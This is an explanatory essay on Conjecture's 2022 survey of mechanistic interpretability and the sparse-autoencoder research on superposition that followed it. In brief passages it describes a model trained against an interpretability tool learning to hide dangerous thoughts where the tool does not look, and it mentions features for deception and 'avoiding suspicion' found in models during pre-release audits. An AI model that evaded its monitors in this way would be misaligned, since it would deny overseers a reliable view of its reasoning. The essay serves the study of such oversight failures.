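# Conjecture's 2022 map of mechanistic interpretability: its themes, the sparse dictionary work that followed, and the company's change of course

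## What the November 2022 post said

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Training produces those computations by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does its task well, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how the network does it. Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI took up the subject because a model that behaves well in tests could be doing many different things internally, some of them dangerous.

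Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) surveys the field as it stood that autumn. Lee Sharkey, Sid Black and Beren Millidge wrote it, and Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, published it on 16 November. The company had formed in March with three founders and five early employees, according to its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). Black was one of the founders. He also co-founded EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, according to *Sid Black*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Millidge, the head of research, had come from computational neuroscience at Oxford. Sharkey was a research engineer, and his MATS profile, *Lee Sharkey*, lists him as a principal investigator at the interpretability company Goodfire. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai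 and colleagues, is a larger survey of the same field.

The 2022 post reports discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, along with some independent researchers, as Conjecture's team understood them. Its opening paragraph says that it is neither a review of past work nor a research agenda. The post names Neel Nanda, Tristan Hume, Chris Olah, Ryan Greenblatt and William Saunders as commenters, and warns that it may still misrepresent their views. A theme's inclusion therefore shows that people in the field were talking about it, but not that Conjecture meant to work on it.

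Conjecture stated its own priorities elsewhere, most plainly in its April 2022 launch announcement. Conjecture (2022) promised "scalable mechanistic interpretability", with less attention to circuits and more to insights that would carry over to models with many billions of parameters. Its examples were locating and editing facts inside a language model, training a model to label neurons, and studying the high-level algorithms that models use to learn from their prompts.

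### Features and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and a layer's activations together form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in that space. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation.

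In InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers studied closely, some neurons each stand for one feature. For example, certain neurons respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Researchers who find polysemantic neurons cannot explain simply how one layer builds its features from the layer before.

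The explanation that Conjecture's authors adopted came from Anthropic two months earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which they call superposition. Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Set their directions at equal angles, like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

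$$W_1=(1,\,0),\qquad W_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad W_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose an input contains only the first feature, at strength 1. The layer then holds the vector (1, 0). To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of that vector with each feature's direction and gets 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which matches the input. If the first two features both occur at strength 1, their directions add up to (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU both features appear at half strength. If all three occur at strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

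So the arrangement is worthwhile only when features seldom occur together. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, two or more occur together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or roughly one per cent of the inputs that contain any feature at all. If each occurs half the time, this happens on half of all inputs. The example also illustrates polysemanticity, since the first of the layer's two numbers changes whichever feature is present and so can't be given a single label.

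Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data to see whether they would pack features like this. With twenty features and five dimensions, a purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. A network with a ReLU did the same when features were common. As features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but Sharkey, Black and Millidge wrote that the paper had made a compelling case for superposition as a real phenomenon in neural networks. The paper had shown superposition in toy networks, but it was still a hypothesis for large language models, though one that fitted what people had seen of their neurons.

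### Listing every feature

Superposition comes first among the post's object-level research topics, the largest of its four groups of themes, because undoing it could let someone list every feature in a network. They could then check a rule against the whole list and state that no feature breaks it. Researchers at Anthropic hoped for this and called it "enumerative safety". Elhage and colleagues reason that in a network without superposition, features line up with neurons, so listing the neurons lists the features. When directions overlap, a researcher who has found one feature cannot subtract it to make the next easier to see. But a complete list of directions would let a researcher unfold the activations into those of a larger network without superposition, so Elhage and colleagues count any method that enumerates the features as a solution to superposition.

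The rule is more useful if it applies to circuits, so that no feature for deception may take part in a circuit that does something forbidden. Hoping for a model with no such feature makes little sense, since a model that represents the world will represent the deceit in it. To establish the claim about circuits, one would have to know how the features connect, which takes much more than a list of features. Conjecture also mentions more modest uses, such as checking random samples of features or closely examining the parts of a model that matter most for safety.

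They take three strategies from the Anthropic paper:

- **Create models without superposition.** In the toy networks, a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations is enough, at the price of worse performance. For a competitive language model the price could be large, because superposition in effect makes the model bigger. Elhage and colleagues saw some hope in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each input and so can afford more neurons for the same computation.
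- **Find a sparse overcomplete basis afterwards.** Here researchers leave the model alone and look for a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, of which only a few are active at once. If $H$ holds the activations of $m$ neurons on many inputs, the task is to find $H\approx AB$, where the rows of $B$ are $n>m$ feature directions and most entries of $A$ are zero. The model's performance does not suffer, but for a large model the search is a very big computation.
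- **Combine the two.** A developer might reduce superposition a little in training, so that the basis is easier to find later. Training should settle where slightly more or less superposition makes almost no difference to performance, so the first small reduction ought to be nearly free.

Several organisations were already pursuing these strategies, and Sharkey and others at Conjecture published a report on the sparse basis the following month. Researchers disagreed about how central and how tractable superposition was.

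Conjecture's post covers what might go wrong with enumerative safety in one sentence. Researchers might fail to solve superposition, meet "scalability challenges", or run into other barriers, such as features that are not directions. The only other mention of scalability is a remark that finding the basis would probably take large-scale sparse coding. That is brief for a company that had put the word "scalable" at the head of its interpretability programme seven months earlier, but the post reports other people's conversations rather than setting out an agenda. The problem remained in February 2026, when *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described reviewing the 10,000 or more features of a typical sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns such a basis, as still a manual process.

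### Training, theory and automation

The other object-level topics are looser. One is to describe training as a process in which networks acquire circuits. Anthropic had found that language models learn induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, during a short phase of training. This phase leaves a visible bump in the training loss curve. Olah suggested that smooth-looking curves might consist of many such bumps. If so, researchers might one day predict what a model will learn and when. Other topics come from deep learning theory, such as why networks generalise instead of memorising, or whether dangerous circuits exist in a network before training and could emerge during it. The post left open how much any of this would matter to interpretability.

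They were more willing to forecast progress on automation. They expected that models might soon label neurons or directions, quantify their uncertainty about the labels and propose experiments to reduce it. Conjecture's own plans, listed in April, also included neuron labelling. Within six months of the post, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 and then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. It scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the actual activations. Saunders, who had commented on the Conjecture post, led the project with Jeff Wu.

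OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the method covered all 307,200 neurons, and that a little over 1,000 of them, about one in three hundred, received an explanation scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Conjecture had warned that labelling polysemantic neurons would only yield polysemantic labels, and OpenAI lists polysemanticity among the reasons why a neuron may have no short explanation. OpenAI also acknowledges that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation between text and activation, and leaves out what the neuron does further on in the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets out one test of whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that mention the concept, and another, which intervenes on the neuron, of whether it carries the concept causally.

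The labelling method was still in use in June 2026, when *SAEExplainer* (2026) took as its baseline the labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Those labels are based on OpenAI's procedure but written by newer models such as GPT-5. Automating the experiments came later. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that forms a hypothesis about a feature, tests it on real activations and refines it, much as Conjecture's researchers had imagined in 2022.

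*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such agents, built on models including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. Each was given a concept and a dictionary of 131,072 features from one layer of a Google model, and asked for the feature that best matched the concept. The best agent scored 92.91 at separating texts that express the concept from near misses and unrelated texts, against 98.92 for features chosen by experts. The evaluators then added each chosen feature to the model's activations and measured how far the output moved towards the concept. On this test the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features 57.75. The agents also often misread their own measurements. The automated loop exists, but it is much better at finding features that identify texts expressing a concept than features that can make the model produce it.

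### Practices for not being fooled

The second group of themes concerns research practice, motivated by the worry that a researcher can easily believe a wrong explanation of a network. One remedy is to practise on networks whose correct explanation is known. The post suggests compiling a network from a program instead of training it, as someone learning to reverse engineer software might first write and compile the source code. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023), released by DeepMind in January 2023, is a compiler of this kind. It turns programs in RASP, a small language designed around the operations of a transformer (the architecture behind language models), into transformer weights. One example program computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks every x, an attention head averages the marks, and each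 quantity is stored in a named dimension. Researchers can therefore check whether an interpretability method recovers the computation correctly.

Tracr's drawback is that it gives every variable its own dimensions, so the compiled networks start with no superposition and look little like trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed them into fewer dimensions. As in the toy models, the compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. The post more likely described an idea that people at DeepMind were already working on than inspired Tracr, since two months is very little time to conceive and build a compiler.

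The post also suggested that researchers agree on model systems, like the fruit fly and the mouse in biology. InceptionV1 had filled this role for image classifiers, but transformers had nothing comparable. The post called for open models in several sizes, with many saved checkpoints from training and a record of which data the model saw at each step. It also called for several copies trained from different random seeds, so that researchers could make statistical claims, but said cost would probably limit these copies to small models.

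*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, April 2023) supplied most of this. Its suite has sixteen models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints, and tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training data. The suite has yielded the sort of findings about training that the post hoped for, though not yet in terms of circuits. For example, in models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, how well the model handles a term correlates with how often the term occurs in the data, but only after 65,000 training steps. Pythia offered only one training run per size, however. *PolyPythias* (2025) added more seeds, but only for models of up to 410 million parameters, because computing power was limited. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), which studies how similar separately trained models become, analyses only five of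 that suite's ten runs per size because of limited resources.

Sharkey, Black and Millidge also asked for interpretations that rest on the theory of causality. The claim that a circuit produces a behaviour is causal, and can be tested by changing the circuit and watching the behaviour. They conclude that the field should hold itself to a higher standard of evidence than biology, where such experiments are harder to do. They point to Redwood Research, which was developing methods for this, including causal scrubbing, a test that swaps out the activations a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks that the behaviour survives. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* remarks that causal scrubbing looks closely related to, and may have duplicated, earlier work by Geiger, Icard and Potts, which safety researchers did not seem to have engaged with deeply. This is a fair criticism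 of the post, which drew on conversations among five organisations and so could easily miss good work done elsewhere.

### People, tools and routes to impact

The third group of themes is about building the field. The post notes that the field had grown quickly, mostly outside universities, and suggests hiring more independent researchers and recruiting computational neuroscientists, physicists and engineers. It also singles out poor tools as a barrier. Standard software ran models efficiently but made it hard to see or alter what happened inside them. Nanda had begun a library called EasyTransformer to fix this after leaving Anthropic, frustrated with the tools available to outsiders. Now called TransformerLens, it lets a user record any internal activation and edit it while the model runs. For years its maintainers had to reimplement every new kind of model by hand, and they fell behind.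 *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a redesign that wraps existing implementations instead and supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Of the practical improvements the post called for, better tools have come closest to being fully achieved.

The fourth group concerns how interpretability would make AI safer. Nanda and Beth Barnes had each compiled lists of possible routes, and Conjecture adds that each route becomes available only once interpretability has reached a certain level of progress. Its example is the use of interpretability in training itself. If a developer penalises a model whenever a tool detects a dangerous thought, and the tool is not robust enough for this use, the model may learn to have such thoughts where the tool does not look. Using the tool too early would then also ruin it for inspecting the model after training, where it might otherwise have been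 useful.

The post also lists ways in which the research could do harm. A better theory of deep learning may help people build more capable systems as much as it helps them understand those systems. Capabilities researchers might use interpretability directly, to find and repair the circuits behind a model's failures. Making deep learning partly trustworthy might tempt actors, such as the military, who would otherwise have avoided it. Companies might use interpretability for "safety washing", overselling the safety of a dangerous model and giving others false confidence in it. Enumerative safety could create false confidence even when everyone is honest, because a researcher with a long list of features has no obvious way to tell whether it is complete.

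## The view that superposition can be undone with a sparse dictionary

Conjecture's researchers tested one of the three strategies against superposition themselves, the search for a sparse basis. In December 2022, a month after the survey, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It gave the strongest evidence yet for the strategy, because a very simple method recovered almost all the features in artificial data whose true features were known. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the method might learn a dictionary that rebuilt the activations accurately but had little to do with the underlying features.

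### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a vector of activations as a mixture of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let $x$ be the activation vector. The first half, the encoder, multiplies $x$ by a matrix $M$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a ReLU. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each resulting coefficient $c_j$ by a dictionary direction $d_j$ and adds everything up:

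$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j c_j d_j$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make this loss small:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_j |c_j|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Every direction $d_j$ must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the directions long and the coefficients small.

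The loss contains no term for the true features, but its sparsity penalty can favour a dictionary that matches them. Suppose a feature points along (1, 0) and often occurs alone at strength 1. A dictionary that contains this direction rebuilds the vector perfectly with a single coefficient of 1. A dictionary that contains (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) instead also rebuilds it perfectly, using 0.625 of each, but its coefficients add up to 1.25, so it incurs a larger penalty. In the toy experiments, autoencoders with too weak a penalty rebuilt the data well but missed the features.

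Sharkey, Braun and Millidge measured recovery with the mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. They found each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any direction in the dictionary, then averaged these scores over the true features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has learned (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). The best match for (1, 0) scores 0.8 and the best match for (0, 1) scores 1, so the mean is 0.9. Neither the order of the directions in the dictionary nor the extra third direction affects the score.

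### Recovery on toy data

The toy dataset had 512 true features in 256 dimensions. Each feature was a random direction, and each data point mixed about five of them at random strengths between 0 and 1. Some features occurred more often than others. With the right settings, the autoencoder recovered almost all the features. Penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked, and so did dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features.

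In a real network nobody knows the true features, so nobody can compute this score. The report therefore proposes three ways of choosing the penalty and the dictionary size without it:

- **Dead elements.** Some dictionary elements stop responding to any input. In the toy data this almost never happened until the dictionary had more elements than there were true features, so one can enlarge the dictionary until elements start to die.
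- **Flat stretches in the loss.** As the penalty coefficient rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly level for a while and then jumps. The L1 term has a similar flat stretch. Recovery was good where the two overlapped.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** There are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong but only one way to be right, so two dictionaries that are both big enough should contain the same directions.

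The third test is less reliable than it sounds. In the toy results, agreement looks highest for a dictionary half the true size, perhaps because a small dictionary learns the most common features correctly and leaves out the rest.

The search was also harder than it needed to be, since larger dictionaries seemed to require a larger penalty coefficient, $\alpha$. In the comments on Conjecture's report, Charlie Steiner asked whether the code divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, and Sharkey confirmed that it did. Doubling the dictionary size therefore halved the penalty on a given dictionary coefficient, and the researcher had to double $\alpha$ to compensate. Sharkey at first defended the division as a practical choice, but in a later retrospective called it "pretty silly".

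### From a small language model to two papers

The team then trained the autoencoders on the MLP layers of a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, which they had also trained themselves. MLP layers are blocks of neurons that read from and write to the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer. In this model, the residual stream had 256 dimensions.

None of the three tests gave a clear answer. No dictionary elements died, even in the largest dictionaries. If this test worked as it had on toy data, the model had more than 100,000 features, or about 390 per dimension of the residual stream. The losses had no obvious best point, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. The report lists possible reasons, including incomplete training, noise, too little superposition in the toy data, and features that spread over a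 range of directions.

Conjecture described the figure of 100,000 as very weak evidence, but said that if it was right, extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to inspect a model repeatedly during training. Building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive". Sharkey later regretted giving a specific number, because many readers took it too seriously despite the caveats.

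In April 2023, *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, made the number look less alarming. The toy data now had eight times as many features as dimensions, after commenters had objected that twice as many was too few. The language model was much smaller than before, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions and 64 neurons in the layer they studied. The results from the toy data and the language model now looked much more alike, and the team suspected that they had severely undertrained the earlier autoencoders. They estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to the 9 in dates beginning with 19. Of 31 randomly chosen dictionary elements on their slides, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so.

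Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders had to rebuild it. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs reproduced the toy experiments and published their code, and in June 2023 *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported that the update's core results also held in another tiny model. It also showed that, without the division by dictionary size, one penalty coefficient suited a wide range of sizes. The evidence on undertraining was mixed, since agreement between dictionaries kept rising with more training, but slowly.

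The replication's most useful finding was that the average score combined two distinct groups of dictionary elements. Some were nearly identical from one dictionary to the next, while others matched no better than random directions would. The average could therefore be poor even while the number of features that the method found every time was growing, though the December results can't show whether this happened in the larger model.

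Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, moved to models that other people used. Sharkey supervised the project. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, from the open suite that EleutherAI had released that April, and used the same weights, transposed, for encoder and decoder. They scored the dictionary elements with OpenAI's method for explaining neurons. The elements scored higher than the model's own dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage was large only in early layers and nearly disappeared by the last. Even in an early layer, some elements were poorly explained, with the first five scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

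They also tested whether the elements mattered to the model's behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice gives something to Bob, the model should predict "Bob". By editing activations along dictionary directions, they could shift the prediction to another name with fewer and smaller changes than they needed with one of the statistical decompositions. But the dictionaries lost a good deal of information. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the reconstruction made the model much worse. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among, rose from 25 to 40.

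Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), followed in October. The team chose a model with only one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with about 10 million for the Pythia work. They gave the encoder and decoder separate weights and periodically reset dead elements so that these could learn something new.

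They examined a dictionary of 4,096 elements most closely. One element responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the places where the element was active. When they held the element at its maximum, the model produced Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to this element. A team member also scored a sample of elements and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for dictionary elements and 0 for neurons.

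Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. This harmed the model's performance 21 per cent as much as deleting the activations, so the dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the model uses the features, but the remaining few per cent may be spread over a very large number of rare features.

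Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. The 512-element dictionary had one element for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and the 4,096-element dictionary had three. One of the three responded to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. The tests in the December report all assumed that there was a correct number of features, and this splitting weakens that assumption. Bricken and colleagues suspect that there may be no such number, or that getting it exactly right matters less than it had seemed. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to mark a best setting.

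Anthropic had meanwhile given up on the alternative that had attracted Conjecture, training a language model without superposition. Its argument uses a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model guesses between two words each time, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. The argument doesn't rule out every attempt to build clearer models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead forced most of a model's weights to zero, and found small circuits whose parts often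 matched natural concepts.

### Cost, scale and a flaw in the penalty

The worry about compute remained after the estimate that had prompted it was out of date. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one GPU, with orders of magnitude less compute than the original model had needed. But Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 elements per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters. They too thought the autoencoder might end up needing more compute than the model.

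Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three dictionaries that Anthropic had trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million elements, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a time. Some features represented the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and deception. The share of dead elements rose from 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 65 per cent in the largest, which had about 12 million live elements.

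*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a member of the Pythia team, remarks that the design had hardly changed in eight months. The advance was mostly in scale. It also doubts that the method could find all of a model's features, or even all those relevant to safety, and enumerative safety depends on finding them.

The largest open collection of dictionaries is now Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. A large laboratory can therefore build dictionaries for large models, but nobody knows how much data and computation a complete dictionary would require, because nobody can yet tell when a dictionary is complete.

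By then designers had also moved away from the original penalty. The L1 term charges for the size of each coefficient, so it makes active features look weaker than they are. A reader of Sharkey's retrospective worked out the simplest case. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature, whose true value is 2, and must choose an estimate $x$ to minimise

$$(x-2)^2+x$$

The derivative, $2(x-2)+1$, is zero at $x=1.5$. The best answer is therefore half a unit too low, and more training won't fix it. Researchers call this error shrinkage. Sharkey had expected it on theoretical grounds and had heard privately that others had observed it.

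Later designs separate detecting whether a feature is active from estimating its strength. JumpReLU, for example, sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), an audit of the tools that practitioners use, worked with JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2 that keep only 10 to 20 of their 16,384 elements active. A newer variant, *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), divides a fixed number of active elements among a model's layers.

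Laboratories now use the features to examine models before release. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists them among the practical tools used in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, the company trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Conjecture's survey had mentioned a modest use for such work, which was to examine the parts of a model that matter most for safety. Current practice is closer to that than to a complete list of features. Doubts also remain about what the dictionaries find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained models and for models with random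 weights.

### How much the interim report contributed

Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer in 2021, before Conjecture's work. The interim report contributed a simpler method and showed that it could recover known features. Cunningham and colleagues write that they built on the report and that it motivated their work.

The interim report's influence on Anthropic is harder to judge. In a comment on the report, Hume, who had co-written *Toy Models of Superposition* and would co-write *Towards Monosemanticity*, said that Anthropic had been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders, but hadn't looked at any of the three tests for choosing a dictionary size. Trenton Bricken, the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, had long been interested in the subject himself, which led to his doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural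 Networks*. The interim report thanks Bricken for comments, so the two groups were in touch before it came out.

Bricken and colleagues write that the approach was "independently investigated" in the interim reports, and that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit" for concentrating on it when Anthropic was studying it as one of several approaches. These statements are compatible, since Anthropic already had the method and the report may have encouraged the company to give it priority. (The paper also mistakenly describes Conjecture's six-layer model as having one layer.) Robert Huben, of the Pythia team, wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups had followed Conjecture's lead, but he didn't know how directly Anthropic had done so.

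Sharkey estimated that the report sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Two teams had used the report, and he saw this as partial support for Conjecture's policy of publishing quickly. The lower half of his range seems more likely for Anthropic's work, given what Hume said at the time. The report had its clearest effect outside Anthropic, where it gave a small group with little money a method they could reproduce and improve within months.

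There is no sign that the November survey had a comparable influence. Its idea of a sparse basis came from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the interim report also opens by giving Anthropic's results as the reason for its search. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* and the interim report, but not the survey.

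## The view that directions are not enough

Sparse dictionaries address superposition, but Conjecture warned in its November 2022 survey that solving superposition would probably not solve interpretability. One worry was that networks might encode features by the magnitude of an activation vector as well as its direction. A short vector would then have a different meaning from a long one pointing the same way. A label that a researcher had checked on short vectors would be wrong for long ones, and someone who looked only at directions might wrongly conclude that a capable model was safe.

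Networks might also use forms of representation that nobody yet knows how to recognise. Conjecture's example is variable binding. Suppose a model reads about a red square and a blue circle. If it adds the directions for red, square, blue and circle, it gets the same vector as it would for a blue square and a red circle. Vector Symbolic Architectures, a family of schemes for storing structured information in vectors, avoid this by combining each colour with its shape using an operation other than addition. Transformers might be able to emulate them. A researcher with only a list of colour and shape directions could not tell which colour went with which shape.

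The last worry was that representations might be too messy for human concepts. At one extreme, researchers expected clearly identifiable features and circuits, with larger recurring structures built from them. At the other, they expected networks to learn compressed versions of large, dense correlations in the world, which nobody could reduce to features that people understand. Most placed large transformers somewhere between. Researchers near the first extreme have good reason to keep cataloguing features and circuits, while those near the second would shift effort from that to more abstract causal models of how a network behaves in safety-critical settings.

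### The polytope lens

The worry about magnitude came out of Conjecture's own research. In September 2022, two months before the survey, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed describing networks by regions of activation space instead of directions. Two ReLU neurons that read a point $(x, y)$ are enough to show what these regions are:

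$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-2)$$

The first neuron is on to the right of the line $x=0$, and the second is on above the line $x+y=2$. The lines cross, so they divide the plane into four regions, called polytopes:

| Region | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x>0,\ x+y>2$ | both | $(x,\ x+y-2)$ |
| $x>0,\ x+y<2$ | first | $(x,\ 0)$ |
| $x<0,\ x+y>2$ | second | $(0,\ x+y-2)$ |
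| $x<0,\ x+y<2$ | neither | $(0,\ 0)$ |

The layer applies one linear function plus a constant within each region, but that function differs between regions. The points (½, ½) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction, but the layer turns the first into (½, 0) and the second into (3, 4). A later neuron that takes only the second number as input would respond to the longer vector but not the shorter one.

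Each region has its own string of ones and zeros, which records which neurons are on. Neighbouring regions differ in one digit, so they usually apply similar functions. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature is a group of nearby regions that apply similar functions. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so regions are much harder to reason about than directions.

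Black and colleagues tested the idea on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. They grouped nearby activations, and most groups had one clear meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Grouping the on-off codes alone also worked. These results are weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because any fairly smooth network treats nearby activations alike. A harder test used 64 directions that a standard statistical method had extracted from one layer of GPT-2 small. If meaning depended strongly on the region, these directions might mean different things at different magnitudes. Most had a single meaning, which favours the view the paper set out to amend.

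The evidence about boundaries was mixed too. In InceptionV1, the activations for two images of different classes had more boundaries between them, per unit of distance, than the activations for two images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. Black and colleagues also multiplied a layer's activations by larger and larger numbers, which can change the network's classification from "cougar" to "cheetah". They had predicted dense boundaries wherever the classification changed, but the boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero, and at large magnitudes the classification often changed where boundaries were sparse. In their discussion section, they wrote that they were not sure whether polytopes were worth the added complexity.

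Neel Nanda raised a difficulty specific to transformers, which rescale the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length each time a layer reads from it. In the example above, (½, ½) and (3, 3) would become the same vector before they reached the two neurons. Nanda thought this should push transformers strongly towards meaningful directions. The Conjecture team found that reasonable and said they had not thought much about the rescaling, but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. They added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere.

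Nanda answered that the directions view already does this. Researchers read directions before and after a nonlinear step, and the circuit is the account of how the step turns one set into the other, so the view doesn't assume that the whole network is linear. Nanda's analysis of a small network that learned modular addition was an example. For the two neurons above, the account would be that the second fires when $x+y$ exceeds 2, without listing the four regions.

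For transformers, Nanda's argument is stronger. The polytope description is mathematically correct, but it is also correct for a network with random weights, so its correctness doesn't show that it is useful for interpreting a trained one. It also gave researchers no way to break an activation into parts. Another reader asked how polytopes would isolate what photographs of sunny days have in common, so that one could add it to a photograph of a duck. Directions allow this by adding two vectors, but the team said that how to do it with polytopes was one of the major questions they still had to answer.

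### What autoencoders leave unsolved

Sharkey went on to work with directions in the sparse autoencoder report, but a year later listed several things that the method did not do. Besides shrinkage, there were three:

- **The features may not be the network's own.** An autoencoder finds directions that are separable in the activations. Suppose a layer's activations happen to reveal whether a text uses British spelling, but no later layer makes use of this. The autoencoder still has to reconstruct it, and may spend a feature on it. Sharkey also suspected that the learned features were too fine-grained.
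- **Nothing describes how features interact.** A researcher still has to work out how the features in one layer produce those in the next.
- **Attention heads remain hard to read.** These components move information between positions in a text. One head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job.

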